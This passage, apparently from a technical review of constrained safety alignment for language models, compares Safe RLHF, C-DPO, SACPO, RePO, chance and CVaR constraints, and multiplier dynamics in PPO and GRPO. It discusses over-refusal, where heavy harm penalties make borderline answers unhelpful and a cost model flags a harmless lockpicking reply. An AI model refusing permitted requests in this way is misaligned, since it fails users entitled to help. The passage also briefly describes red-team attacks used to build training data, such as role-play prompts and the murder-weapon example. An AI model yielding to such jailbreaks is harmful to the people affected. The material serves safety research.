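
### Three rounds of training

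Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. They chose it partly because it gives both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompt. Without such variation, as noted earlier, the multiplier has no effect.

In each round the researchers sampled three to six responses per prompt from the latest model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round's model became the reference model for the next, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved within a round but not over all three.

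Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Beaver-v1, for example, refused to name the ideal murder weapon but then discussed the merits of knives and guns. In other attacks, the researchers asked the model to play a role, to list the advantages of something harmful, or to write a program that judged officials by race.

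Human annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. They also rated Beaver-v3 considerably more helpful in pairwise comparisons. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure what the constraint contributed. Beaver-v3 also had three rounds of fresh labels and training on the attacks that had fooled its predecessors, and part of the evaluation set came from those attacks. Every conversation was a single question and answer. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model responds.

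### The comparison with fixed weights

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a fixed weight ν and trained models on R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

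The comparison shows that a coarse search over fixed weights can miss a good trade-off that an updated multiplier finds in a single run, but it can't show that every fixed weight is worse. With strong duality and a KL penalty of fixed strength, training at a constant weight of λ* has the same best policy as the constrained problem. Only two of the seven weights are between 0.5 and 5, so a good weight may lie between the tested values. A better control would have been a run with ν fixed at the multiplier's final value.

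Two features of the set-up also make the result harder to interpret. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary KL penalty, its strength stayed the same as ν grew, while in Safe RLHF it grows with λ, so the runs differed in more than the weight. The prompts may also matter because, according to *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, the original study judged helpfulness and harmlessness on the same adversarial prompts, where safe models tend to get undeservedly high helpfulness ratings.

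### C-DPO: updating the multiplier without PPO

The successors replace PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. DPO starts from the closed-form policy described earlier. Without a cost, that formula can be solved for the reward:

R(x,y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x.

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the last term, because both responses answer the same prompt. With y₁ now the preferred response, the loss is

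−ln σ( β ln( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ).

Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the reference model and lowers that of rejected ones. It needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs.

A constrained version of DPO needs preference labels that reflect R − λC, and nobody has asked annotators for those. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, generate them automatically. Their method, C-DPO, first scores every response in the dataset with existing reward and cost models. In each round, it labels the response with the higher R − λC as preferred, trains a model on these labels with DPO, and measures that model's average cost on four responses to each of 1,000 prompts. It then uses the measured cost to update λ for the next round. After the last round, it considers the models from all rounds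 and returns the one with the highest reward among those whose measured cost was within the limit.

Liu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B and set the limit at 0. Over 15 rounds, λ settled near 0.4. They compared the resulting models with Beaver-v1 on 2,000 test prompts from BeaverTails:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on reward alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
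| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO at λ = 0.4 meets the limit and has a much higher reward than Beaver-v1. However, Beaver-v1 started from an older model and ended far below the limit, so it lost reward that it could have kept while still meeting the constraint. Because of these differences, the table doesn't show how much of the reward gap is due to the algorithm. The scores also came from the same reward and cost models that were used to train C-DPO.

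The average cost also doesn't show how harmful many of the responses were. At λ = 0.4, individual costs had a spread of 16.7 around the mean, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model gave more harmful responses than the one at λ = 1. One of their samples is a step-by-step answer on smuggling goods across a border.

The C-DPO paper proves strong duality under Slater's condition, for a policy that can assign any probability to each response in a finite set. It also proves that DPO finds the best policy for a given λ if the dataset is very large and its labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. The implementation doesn't meet the condition on labels, because it always labels the higher-scoring response the winner, even when that response leads by 0.1 points and should win only 52 per cent of the time under the formula. The update for λ also omits the maximum with zero,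 the flaw that Huang and colleagues pointed out.

### SACPO: first helpfulness, then safety

C-DPO trains a new model every time λ changes. Stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation (SACPO) avoids this by training for helpfulness once and then for safety once. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* justifies the sequence with a short theorem. Because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), the best constrained policy can be written as

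π*(y|x) ∝ π_R(y|x) · exp( −λ* C(x,y) / β ),

where π_R is the best policy for the reward alone. So a developer can first train on helpfulness with penalty strength β, then treat the result as the reference model and train on safety with strength β/λ*. The order of the two stages makes no difference in theory, and the datasets need not share any prompts. A developer can also start from a model that someone else has already trained to be helpful.

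The theorem uses λ*, but SACPO doesn't provide a way to find it. The researchers tried a range of values for β/λ by hand, because they considered repeated updates too slow and the measured cost of a language model too noisy. As a shortcut, they also proposed training one model with a deliberately large λ, then averaging its weights with those of the helpful model in various proportions. The theorem doesn't cover this averaging, since mixing the weights of two networks does not in general give the policy for an intermediate λ.

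In tests on Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 preferred the best SACPO models to Safe RLHF's models on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is evidence that a well-chosen fixed weight can compete with an updated multiplier, although the training algorithm differed too. Changing the order of the stages usually made little difference, as the theorem predicts, but in one setting it clearly changed the results. The researchers suspect this happened because the network could not represent the ideal policy or because DPO had not reached the optimum.

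Two further theorems bound the lost reward and the constraint violation. They assume that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features, and that the policy is exactly optimal for the estimated scores. The bounds grow exponentially with the estimation error. With β = 0.1, a total error of 0.2 multiplies the bound on the violation by about 55. That total includes the distance between the chosen λ and λ*, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* points out that this distance can be arbitrarily large.

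### One-shot dualisation: the multiplier first

Huang and colleagues use the procedure described earlier to compute λ* before training instead of guessing it. Their first algorithm, MoCAN, then trains the model once with DPO on R − λ*C. Unlike C-DPO, MoCAN draws each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which is necessary for the equivalence with the constrained problem.

The second algorithm, PECAN, needs no reward or cost model. It trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness rankings and another on the safety rankings, then uses the log-ratio between each of these models and the reference model in place of the reward and cost scores. The rest of the procedure is the same. PECAN works only because the constraint is a margin over the reference model, since rankings alone would not be enough for an absolute threshold.

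Computing λ* in advance relies on a good sample of responses from the reference model. The dual function averages exp((R − λC)/β) over responses, so at β = 0.1 a response whose R − λC is one point higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much. A few high-scoring responses can therefore determine the estimate, and 128 samples per prompt will often miss responses that the reference model gives less than 1 per cent of the time.

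The theorems cover three steps. First, if the dual function is curved near its minimum, gradient descent finds λ*. Second, the policy that is exactly optimal for λ* solves the constrained problem. Third, if the reward and cost models have small errors, the lost reward and the constraint violation are at most proportional to those errors. All three results assume that the policy can be any distribution over responses. The third also assumes that the true optimal policy meets the limit under the imperfect cost model, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* calls hard to verify. Huang and colleagues measure the errors on the reference model's responses, but training moves the model towards different ones.

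### Primal-dual DPO: two models instead of three

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to update the multiplier λ without keeping separate reward and cost models in memory. Safe RLHF, C-DPO and MoCAN each need both of these models as well as the language model. Primal-dual DPO first trains a helpful model π_R with ordinary DPO, and uses the log-ratio of π_R to the reference model in place of a reward score. It then trains the final model on the safety rankings over a series of rounds in which λ changes.

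For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the loss in each round simplifies to

−ln σ( (β/λ) · [ ln( π_R(y₁|x) / π(y₁|x) ) − ln( π_R(y₂|x) / π(y₂|x) ) ] ).

The original reference model cancels out, leaving the loss that SACPO minimises in its safety stage when it uses DPO. For a given λ, the two methods therefore train on the same objective. The important addition is the search for λ, which SACPO leaves to the developer.

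The paper proves bounds on lost reward and constraint violation for the policy the algorithm returns. The bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the possible prompts and responses. A variant removes this dependence by collecting new preferences during training, with a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. The proofs apply only to idealised policies, and the paper leaves neural networks with shared weights to future work. In experiments, the method did better than SACPO but was only comparable to SACPO's weight-averaging shortcut, which has no guarantee.

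### A shared test bed

These methods share much of their evidence as well as their theory. SACPO, one-shot dualisation and primal-dual DPO use PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 response pairs, while C-DPO uses BeaverTails. Overlapping groups of researchers built the two datasets, which define harm by the same 14 categories. C-DPO and MoCAN use public reward and cost models from the same project for both training and evaluation, and Beaver-v1 is the usual baseline.

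Results from a shared test bed are easier to compare, but repeated successes on it are not independent confirmations. If the labels omit some kind of harm, every method trained on them can fail to prevent it and still score well. The tests are also small. SACPO's safety comparison uses 83 prompts, so a win rate of 80 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

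The main experiments on Safe RLHF, C-DPO, SACPO and one-shot dualisation all used models with 7 billion parameters. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* lists this among its limitations and leaves open whether SACPO would work on much larger state-of-the-art models.

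## Does a limit on average harm make each answer safe?

The methods in the previous section all limit the average cost, so very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

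The effect also appears in training. Peng and colleagues picked a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Because the constraint was met from the start, it put little pressure on the model to reduce harm, and Safe RLHF made the model no safer. In the last steps of their runs, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO).

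A limit on average harm can permit unacceptable answers even when costs are never negative. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) considers a non-negative measure of harm, with a limit μ on its average and a level τ that counts as unacceptable. It shows that a fraction α of cases can exceed τ whenever ατ is below μ. With μ = 0.1 and τ = 1, almost 10 per cent of cases can be unacceptably harmful. Markov's inequality bounds the fraction by μ/τ, so the limit cannot permit more than that. If costs can be negative, there is no such bound. A model whose responses cost +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise has an average cost of −0.1, which is within the limit.

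### How RePO works

RePO replaces the cost C with the rectified cost max(C, 0). A safe response then counts as zero, however safe it is, and a harmful one keeps its full cost. The two answers above get rectified costs of 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model no longer meets the limit. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so the limit on every response becomes

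E[ max(C(x,y), 0) ] ≤ 0.

Peng and colleagues prove that the strict problem is equivalent to

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ R − λ max(C, 0) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ].

With the maximum and minimum in this order, the problem is always equivalent to the constrained one, so the theorem doesn't need strong duality. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that alternating updates of the policy and λ will reach the solution.

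The training loop modifies PPO. In each round the model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model classifies each response as safe (C ≤ 0) or unsafe. For a safe response, the update uses only the reward advantage. For an unsafe response, it subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ, as Safe RLHF does for every response. The loop classifies responses by cost rather than cost advantage because an advantage only compares a response with what the model usually produces, so a harmful response can have a favourable cost advantage if the usual answer is worse.

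The penalty then changes according to

λ ← min( λ + α · average of max(C, 0) over the batch, λ_max ),

where α is a step size. Since the average cannot be negative, λ never falls. In an ordinary Lagrangian method, λ settles where the constraint is just met, but here it keeps rising as long as any response in a batch is unsafe, until it reaches the cap. The cap was 15 for Alpaca-7B. Before training, that model's average cost on test prompts was 6.24, and its average rectified cost was at least as high. With the paper's step size of 0.1, the penalty would climb from its lower limit of 1 to the cap in 23 updates at that rate, although the climb slows as violations become rarer.

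Dividing by 1 + λ also limits the effect of a larger penalty. At λ = 15, the cost advantage has 15/16 of its full weight and the reward advantage has 1/16. At λ = 80, the fractions are 80/81 and 1/81. After the first few steps, raising λ mostly removes the remaining incentive to be helpful in an unsafe response.

### Why no finite multiplier is enough

Slater's condition requires a policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit. Here the limit is zero and the average rectified cost cannot be negative, so no policy can meet the condition, whatever the cost model and prompts. Peng and colleagues therefore expect strong duality to fail, and they describe λ as a penalty that never decreases rather than as a Lagrange multiplier.

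In the earlier example with two responses, the rectified cost is 1 for the harmful response A and 0 for the refusal B. With β = 1, the closed-form policy gives A with probability σ(1 − λ), which is 1.8 per cent at λ = 5 and less than one in a million at λ = 15. The probability never reaches zero, but the strict limit permits only the policy that always gives B.

The objective value of that policy is −ln 2, or about −0.69, all of it from the KL penalty. The dual function, ln( ½ exp(1 − λ) + ½ ), falls towards the same value as λ grows, so this example has no duality gap. However, no finite λ attains that value.

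The KL penalty prevents any finite λ from meeting the strict limit, although it helps the last iterate converge under an average limit. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by positive factors, which cannot turn a nonzero probability into zero. If the penalty were removed, any λ above 1 would make "always B" the only best policy. A decoding procedure can instead block responses directly, as in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025).

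Capping λ turns the strict constraint back into an ordinary penalty. A theorem by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, suggests how much safety a finite penalty can provide. Their method, CS-RLHF, applies a fixed λ to the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, but the argument carries over to rectified costs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and some policy is always safe. Leaving the KL penalty aside, that policy scores at least 0, while a policy whose average rectified cost is above R_max/λ scores less than 0. The best policy's average rectified cost is therefore at most R_max/λ. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the bound doubles.)

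With R_max = 10 and λ = 15, the bound is 0.67. A model could stay within it while giving responses with a cost of 5 about 13 per cent of the time. This guarantee also limits only an average, although safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones.

### What RePO achieved

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B to compare RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. In the table, "GPT-4o preference" gives the percentage of prompts on which OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the trained model, then the percentage on which it preferred the starting model.

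| Starting model | Training | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o | Average cost | Change in reward | GPT-4o preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 43.99% | 23.74% | 6.24 | – | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −12.50 | −0.71 | 50.78 / 8.72 |
| | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | −8.32 | −0.19 | 63.17 / 18.22 |
| | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | −13.85 | +1.01 | 67.64 / 7.95 |
| Llama3.2-3B | supervised fine-tuning | 41.59% | 21.98% | 7.51 | – | – |
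| | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −6.92 | −1.20 | 43.99 / 23.06 |
| | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | 4.12 | +2.90 | 40.70 / 30.81 |
| | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | −12.43 | +0.16 | 65.31 / 9.50 |

The Llama3.2-3B rows clearly show safety compensation. Safe RLHF brought the average cost nearly seven points below the limit, but 23 per cent of the responses were still unsafe. RePO produced the highest share of safe responses for both starting models without lowering the reward, but it did not meet the strict limit. Even the cost model that guided its training classified 4 per cent of its responses as unsafe on Alpaca-7B and 9 per cent on Llama3.2-3B.

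The two safety columns use different prompts. The cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. GPT-4o judged responses to 100 prompts from that set and about 400 from four other sets, which cover physical safety, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. One of these prompts asks for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque.

On the 100 shared prompts, GPT-4o rated 81 per cent of the responses from Safe RLHF's Alpaca model and 94 per cent of those from RePO's as safe. These rates are fairly close to the cost model's figures. On the physical safety prompts, the rates were only 22 per cent for Safe RLHF and 49 per cent for RePO. So most of RePO's drop from 96 to 72 per cent comes from the change of prompts rather than a stricter judge.

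RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification, though Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of rectification alone. For Alpaca-7B, the baseline was the published Beaver-v1. For Llama3.2-3B, the researchers trained both models, but RePO's learning rate was two and a half times as high. RePO also multiplied its reward objective by 0.05 and its cost objective by 1, a scaling that the reported settings for Safe RLHF don't include. Some of RePO's gain may come from this heavier weight on harm.

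### The case against strict limits

Pandit and colleagues choose to limit average harm. They argue that enforcing the limit on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". Training would then depend on whichever response the cost model scored as most harmful, and that score might be wrong.

This objection applies less to RePO than to a literal worst-case method. RePO penalises every unsafe response, not just the worst one, and averages the rectified costs over the batch. In a batch of 128, one response with a cost of 20 adds only 0.16 to the average used to update λ.

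Over-refusal is the more practical worry. When Pandit and colleagues fixed the penalty at 30, all of their model's responses fell in the safe region, including those to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past the model's training. But many borderline-safe responses also became much less helpful. With a penalty between 3 and 10, responses stayed more helpful, but many jailbreaks still worked. Both runs penalised average harm, so they show the effect of a heavy penalty rather than of a per-response limit in particular.

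False alarms can matter more under a per-response limit than under an average limit. In one case from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the model replies that nobody can do it without a lockpick. Human reviewers labelled the reply safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model marked it unsafe. Other responses can offset this error under an average limit, whereas a per-response limit requires the model to avoid the reply.

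RePO's results don't show how often this happens. Its reward rose slightly, but most of the test prompts concern risky topics, so they provide little evidence about refusals of harmless requests. Han's separate limit on such refusals would address the problem directly.

### Limits on how often harm occurs

A developer can avoid both safety compensation and an infinite multiplier by limiting the rate of violations:

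P( C(x,y) > 0 ) ≤ α, which is the same as E[ 1{C(x,y) > 0} ] ≤ α,

where α is now the permitted rate and 1{…} is an indicator cost of the kind described earlier. This is an ordinary CMDP, so the theorems on strong duality apply again. Slater's condition holds if some policy violates the limit less often than α.

In the two-response example, the multiplier λ must be 5.6 for a permitted rate of 1 per cent and 10.2 for 0.01 per cent. It grows slowly as the permitted rate falls and stays finite for every positive rate.

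An indicator ignores severity, so a mildly rude answer counts as much as instructions for a weapon. It also gives training less guidance, as Dai and colleagues found with a plain safety classifier, because it scores two harmful responses the same even if one is much worse.

A chance constraint generalises the violation rate by setting a tolerance τ for the cost:

P( C(x,y) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − α.

If the probability covers prompts and responses together, the violations can all occur on prompts about one subject. A developer can prevent this by requiring P( C(x,y) > τ | x ) ≤ α for every prompt x, with the probability taken only over the model's possible responses. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies a chance constraint at the time of answering, to false statements instead of harm. The procedure samples answers until it can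 certify either that the error rate among accepted answers is within the limit or that the limit cannot be met for that question.

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint in supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt in a safety dataset, they measure how much training has reduced the log-probability of a known safe answer, and they allow this loss, Δ, to exceed τ on at most a fraction α of the prompts. Supervised training needs a smooth objective, and an indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so they replace it with a ramp that is never smaller:

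average of max( 1 + b(Δ − τ), 0 ) ≤ α,

where b sets the steepness. (Policy-gradient methods don't need this step, because they only need a score for each sampled response.)

The main experiments use τ = 0.1, b = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values the ramp equals 10 · max(Δ, 0), so the constraint limits the average of max(Δ, 0) to 0.005. RePO uses the same rectification but sets the limit to zero. By Markov's inequality, the limit of 0.005 means that at most 5 per cent of the prompts can have a loss above 0.1.

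The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that was half harmful and tested them on 700 harmful prompts. A moderation model flagged 35 per cent of Qwen-3.5-4B's responses before fine-tuning, 55 to 64 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 34 to 36 per cent after fine-tuning with the constraint. For Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged 79 per cent before fine-tuning and 78 to 79 per cent after fine-tuning with the constraint. The constraint preserves the starting model's behaviour, so it cannot make an unsafe model safe. It also checks the probability of fixed safe answers rather than how harmful the model's own responses are.

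### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. For a cost, it is the average over the worst fraction α of responses, and a standard formula computes it:

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of [ t + E[ max(C − t, 0) ] / α ].

At α = 1, CVaR_α(C) is the ordinary average cost, and as α approaches zero it approaches the cost of the worst response. For the two answers with costs of −10 and +5, CVaR is −2.5 at α = 1, 0 at α = 0.75, and 5 at α = 0.5. That model therefore fails the limit CVaR_α(C) ≤ 0 for every α below 0.75. In any model that meets the limit, at most a fraction α of responses are harmful.

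For a fixed t, the expression in brackets is an ordinary expected cost, so a Lagrangian method can handle it, but the developer must also find a suitable t. Setting t = 0 gives the rectified average again. The limit in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments is 0.005. Dividing it by α = 0.05 gives 0.1, so their constraint also keeps the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of prompts at or below 0.1.

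Work on language models has mostly used CVaR as an objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst α-fraction of responses, with no separate cost limit. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes combining CVaR with a CMDP and learning the constraints from positive and negative demonstrations.

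Small values of α make the estimate noisy. In a batch of 128 responses, the worst 1 per cent is about one response, so the objection about brittle optimisation applies again. Any measured rate or tail average is also only an estimate, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets its limit.

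Even a true rate per response can understate the risk of a long conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one unsafe response is at most the sum of the probabilities at each turn. At 1 per cent per turn, a 20-turn conversation has up to a 20 per cent chance of an unsafe response, or about 18 per cent if the turns are independent. The probability at each turn also depends on the conversation so far, so a rate measured on single questions may not hold by the tenth turn.

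## Does the multiplier still work inside PPO and GRPO?

Limits on the average cost, the rate of violations and the worst cases can all use the multiplier λ. The theorems assume that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy before each update of λ. Training with PPO or GRPO instead takes a few clipped gradient steps on one batch of responses, then updates λ from the same batch. There is usually only one run, and the developer deploys its last checkpoint.

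### Noise, lag and overshoot

A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the cost. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 1 per cent and the true rate is 2 per cent. About 27 per cent of 128-response batches will then contain at most one harmful response, which puts their measured rate below the limit. Updates from those batches lower the multiplier, even though the true rate is twice the limit.

The policy also reacts late, partly because of clipping. Suppose the clipping band is 20 per cent either side of a token's old probability, and each update lowers that probability by 20 per cent. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.01 then takes about 20 updates, however large λ is. The multiplier keeps growing during those updates and peaks when the cost falls to the limit. The penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and after another delay the harm returns. The monitoring agent described earlier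 showed this kind of lag.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the instability with a simple problem. Gradient steps on x increase the product σxy, and gradient steps on y decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both variables are updated at the same time with step size α, the point (x, y) spirals outwards, because each round multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), which is always greater than 1. With ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5 per cent per round, but after 1,000 rounds it is about 145 times as large.

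A KL penalty stops such cycling only if it is strong enough for the step size. In a second example from the same paper, a model chooses between two responses and may give the rewarded one at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model already gives it 30 per cent of the time, so it is the best permitted policy. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates failed to settle on it.

### Reacting to the latest violation

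In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel treated the multiplier as a problem in control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. They added a proportional term and a derivative term, as in the PID controllers that regulate industrial machinery:

λ = max( 0, K_I · sum of violations + K_P · current violation + K_D · recent rise in cost ),

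where the three K's are constants that the developer chooses. As the cost falls back towards the limit, the proportional term shrinks immediately, so the penalty eases before the running sum has had time to fall.

The optimistic method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* comes close to the same rule. In each round, it makes trial updates of the policy and the multiplier, then uses the trial values to make the real updates. For the multiplier, the experiments simplify this to an update that uses 2e_t − e_{t−1} in place of e_t, the violation in round t. These updates add up to the running sum of violations plus the latest violation, apart from a constant. This is a controller with an integral and a proportional term, although the implementation applies it to the logarithm of λ.

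Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use an older technique that adds a squared penalty. With a penalty strength κ and one cost limit, the policy problem in each round becomes

maximise J(π) − (κ/2) · max( 0, C(π) − d + λ/κ )².

The slope of this expression gives the cost a weight of max(0, λ + κ(C(π) − d)), which is again the stored multiplier plus a multiple of the current violation. After solving the problem, the algorithm raises λ by κ/2 times the violation. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls by at most half in one round.

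The squared penalty removes the cycling in the earlier two-response example, which has no KL penalty. The best policy there jumped between always giving the harmful response and never giving it, but now a mixture of the two responses is strictly better than either extreme. With κ = 1 and a limit of 0, the best policy for λ = 0 gives the harmful response 75 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 0.5. The multiplier then rises to 0.25, 0.375 and so on towards 0.5, and the average cost halves each round.

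### What the last-iterate theorems assume

Both papers prove results about the final policy. For a policy that can be any distribution over responses, the optimistic method's distance from the optimum stays within a bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round. For a parametrised policy, the final policy approaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the errors in each update.

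Lu and colleagues prove that their final policy comes within ε of the best permitted reward and within ε of the limit after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². This requires solving the policy problem increasingly accurately in each round. When they solve these problems with gradient steps, the bound on total steps grows as 1/ε⁶, so making ε ten times smaller can take a million times as many steps. Their proofs cover tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state, and log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features.

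A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, meets only some of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it appears | Does a transformer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy is strictly below every limit | Optimistic method | Plausibly, for average harm, since the model can refuse |
| Every response has probability at least p_min | Optimistic method | Yes with unrestricted sampling, but p_min is minute |
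| The set of permitted weights is closed and convex | Optimistic method | Yes, if the developer caps the size of each weight |
| The set of policies is convex | Proof for the optimistic method | Not in general |
| Training can start from every state | Augmented Lagrangian | Only if each whole response counts as one action |
| Every policy problem gets a nearly global solution | Augmented Lagrangian | Nobody can check this |
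| The policy is tabular or log-linear | Augmented Lagrangian | Only if training changes just the output layer |

The assumption about p_min matters even though a softmax output never assigns a probability of exactly zero, because the error bound for parametrised policies contains a term that grows as 1/p_min². With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. No realistic update is accurate enough to keep the bound small. Restricting the model to its more likely tokens raises p_min, but the number of possible responses still grows exponentially with length.

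The proof for the optimistic method also treats the set of policies as convex, but the stated assumption is only that the set of weights is convex. A convex set of weights can produce a set of policies that is not convex. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and gives response A with probability σ(θ) on one prompt and σ(2θ) on another. At θ = 0 both probabilities are 0.5, and at a large θ both are close to 1. A policy halfway between these two would give A with probability of about 0.75 on both prompts. But the weight that gives 0.75 on the first prompt gives 0.9 on the second, so the model cannot represent the halfway policy.

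The last two conditions for the augmented method also conflict. A transformer is log-linear in its choice of the next token if only its output layer is trained. But each state is then a partly written response, and training would have to start from every possible one. Lu and colleagues also require fixed features that can represent the intermediate policies very accurately. They print the permitted error as O(1/ε¹⁶), which would grow as the target became stricter, so they presumably mean ε¹⁶. For ε = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁶ up to a constant.

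The experiments are more encouraging, but they test a weaker claim than the theorems make. The researchers used the optimistic method to train a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with ordinary clipped PPO updates for the policy. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the ordinary method, including 0.5 for the multiplier, while Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04. The optimistic run met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, and the ordinary run ended less safe. This suggests that the optimistic method tolerates badly chosen step sizes, but it doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned ordinary run.

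Lu and colleagues found that their final policies converged without noticeable oscillation in a small grid environment. In the same environment with log-linear policies, PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an ordinary adaptive multiplier, performed about as well despite having no guarantee. The two methods also performed similarly on larger simulated control tasks.

### How GRPO changes the weight on harm

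GRPO introduces a separate problem, because it rescales every score before the policy sees it. The most direct way to add a constraint is to compute S = R − λC for each response and apply GRPO's usual standardisation, which divides by the group's standard deviation σ_S. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows what this does to the multiplier. Let Z_R and Z_C be the reward and cost after each has been standardised separately within the group, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_C. The advantage is then

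A = (σ_R / σ_S) · Z_R − (λσ_C / σ_S) · Z_C.

The effective weight on the standardised cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ. σ_S depends on every multiplier and on how the rewards and costs vary together, so changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights on the reward and on every other constraint.

Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) and costs (1, 0, 0, 0). The first is helpful but harmful, the second is helpful and safe, and the last two are safe but unhelpful. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper.

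| | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the helpful, harmful response | −0.58 | −1.72 |
| Advantage of the helpful, safe response | 1.73 | 0.74 |
| Advantage of each unhelpful, safe response | −0.58 | 0.49 |
| Effective weight on standardised reward | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| Effective weight on standardised cost | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the effective weight on cost by only 7 per cent but shrinks the weight on reward by nearly 90 per cent. The advantage gap between the helpful and unhelpful safe responses falls from 2.31 to 0.25, so the model learns much less about which safe answer is better. Training discourages the unhelpful safe responses at λ = 1 but encourages them at λ = 10.

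The multiplier λ has no effect in groups where only the reward or only the cost varies, because standardisation restores whichever one varies to full strength, however small its weight. For example, only the reward varies when none of the four responses is harmful.

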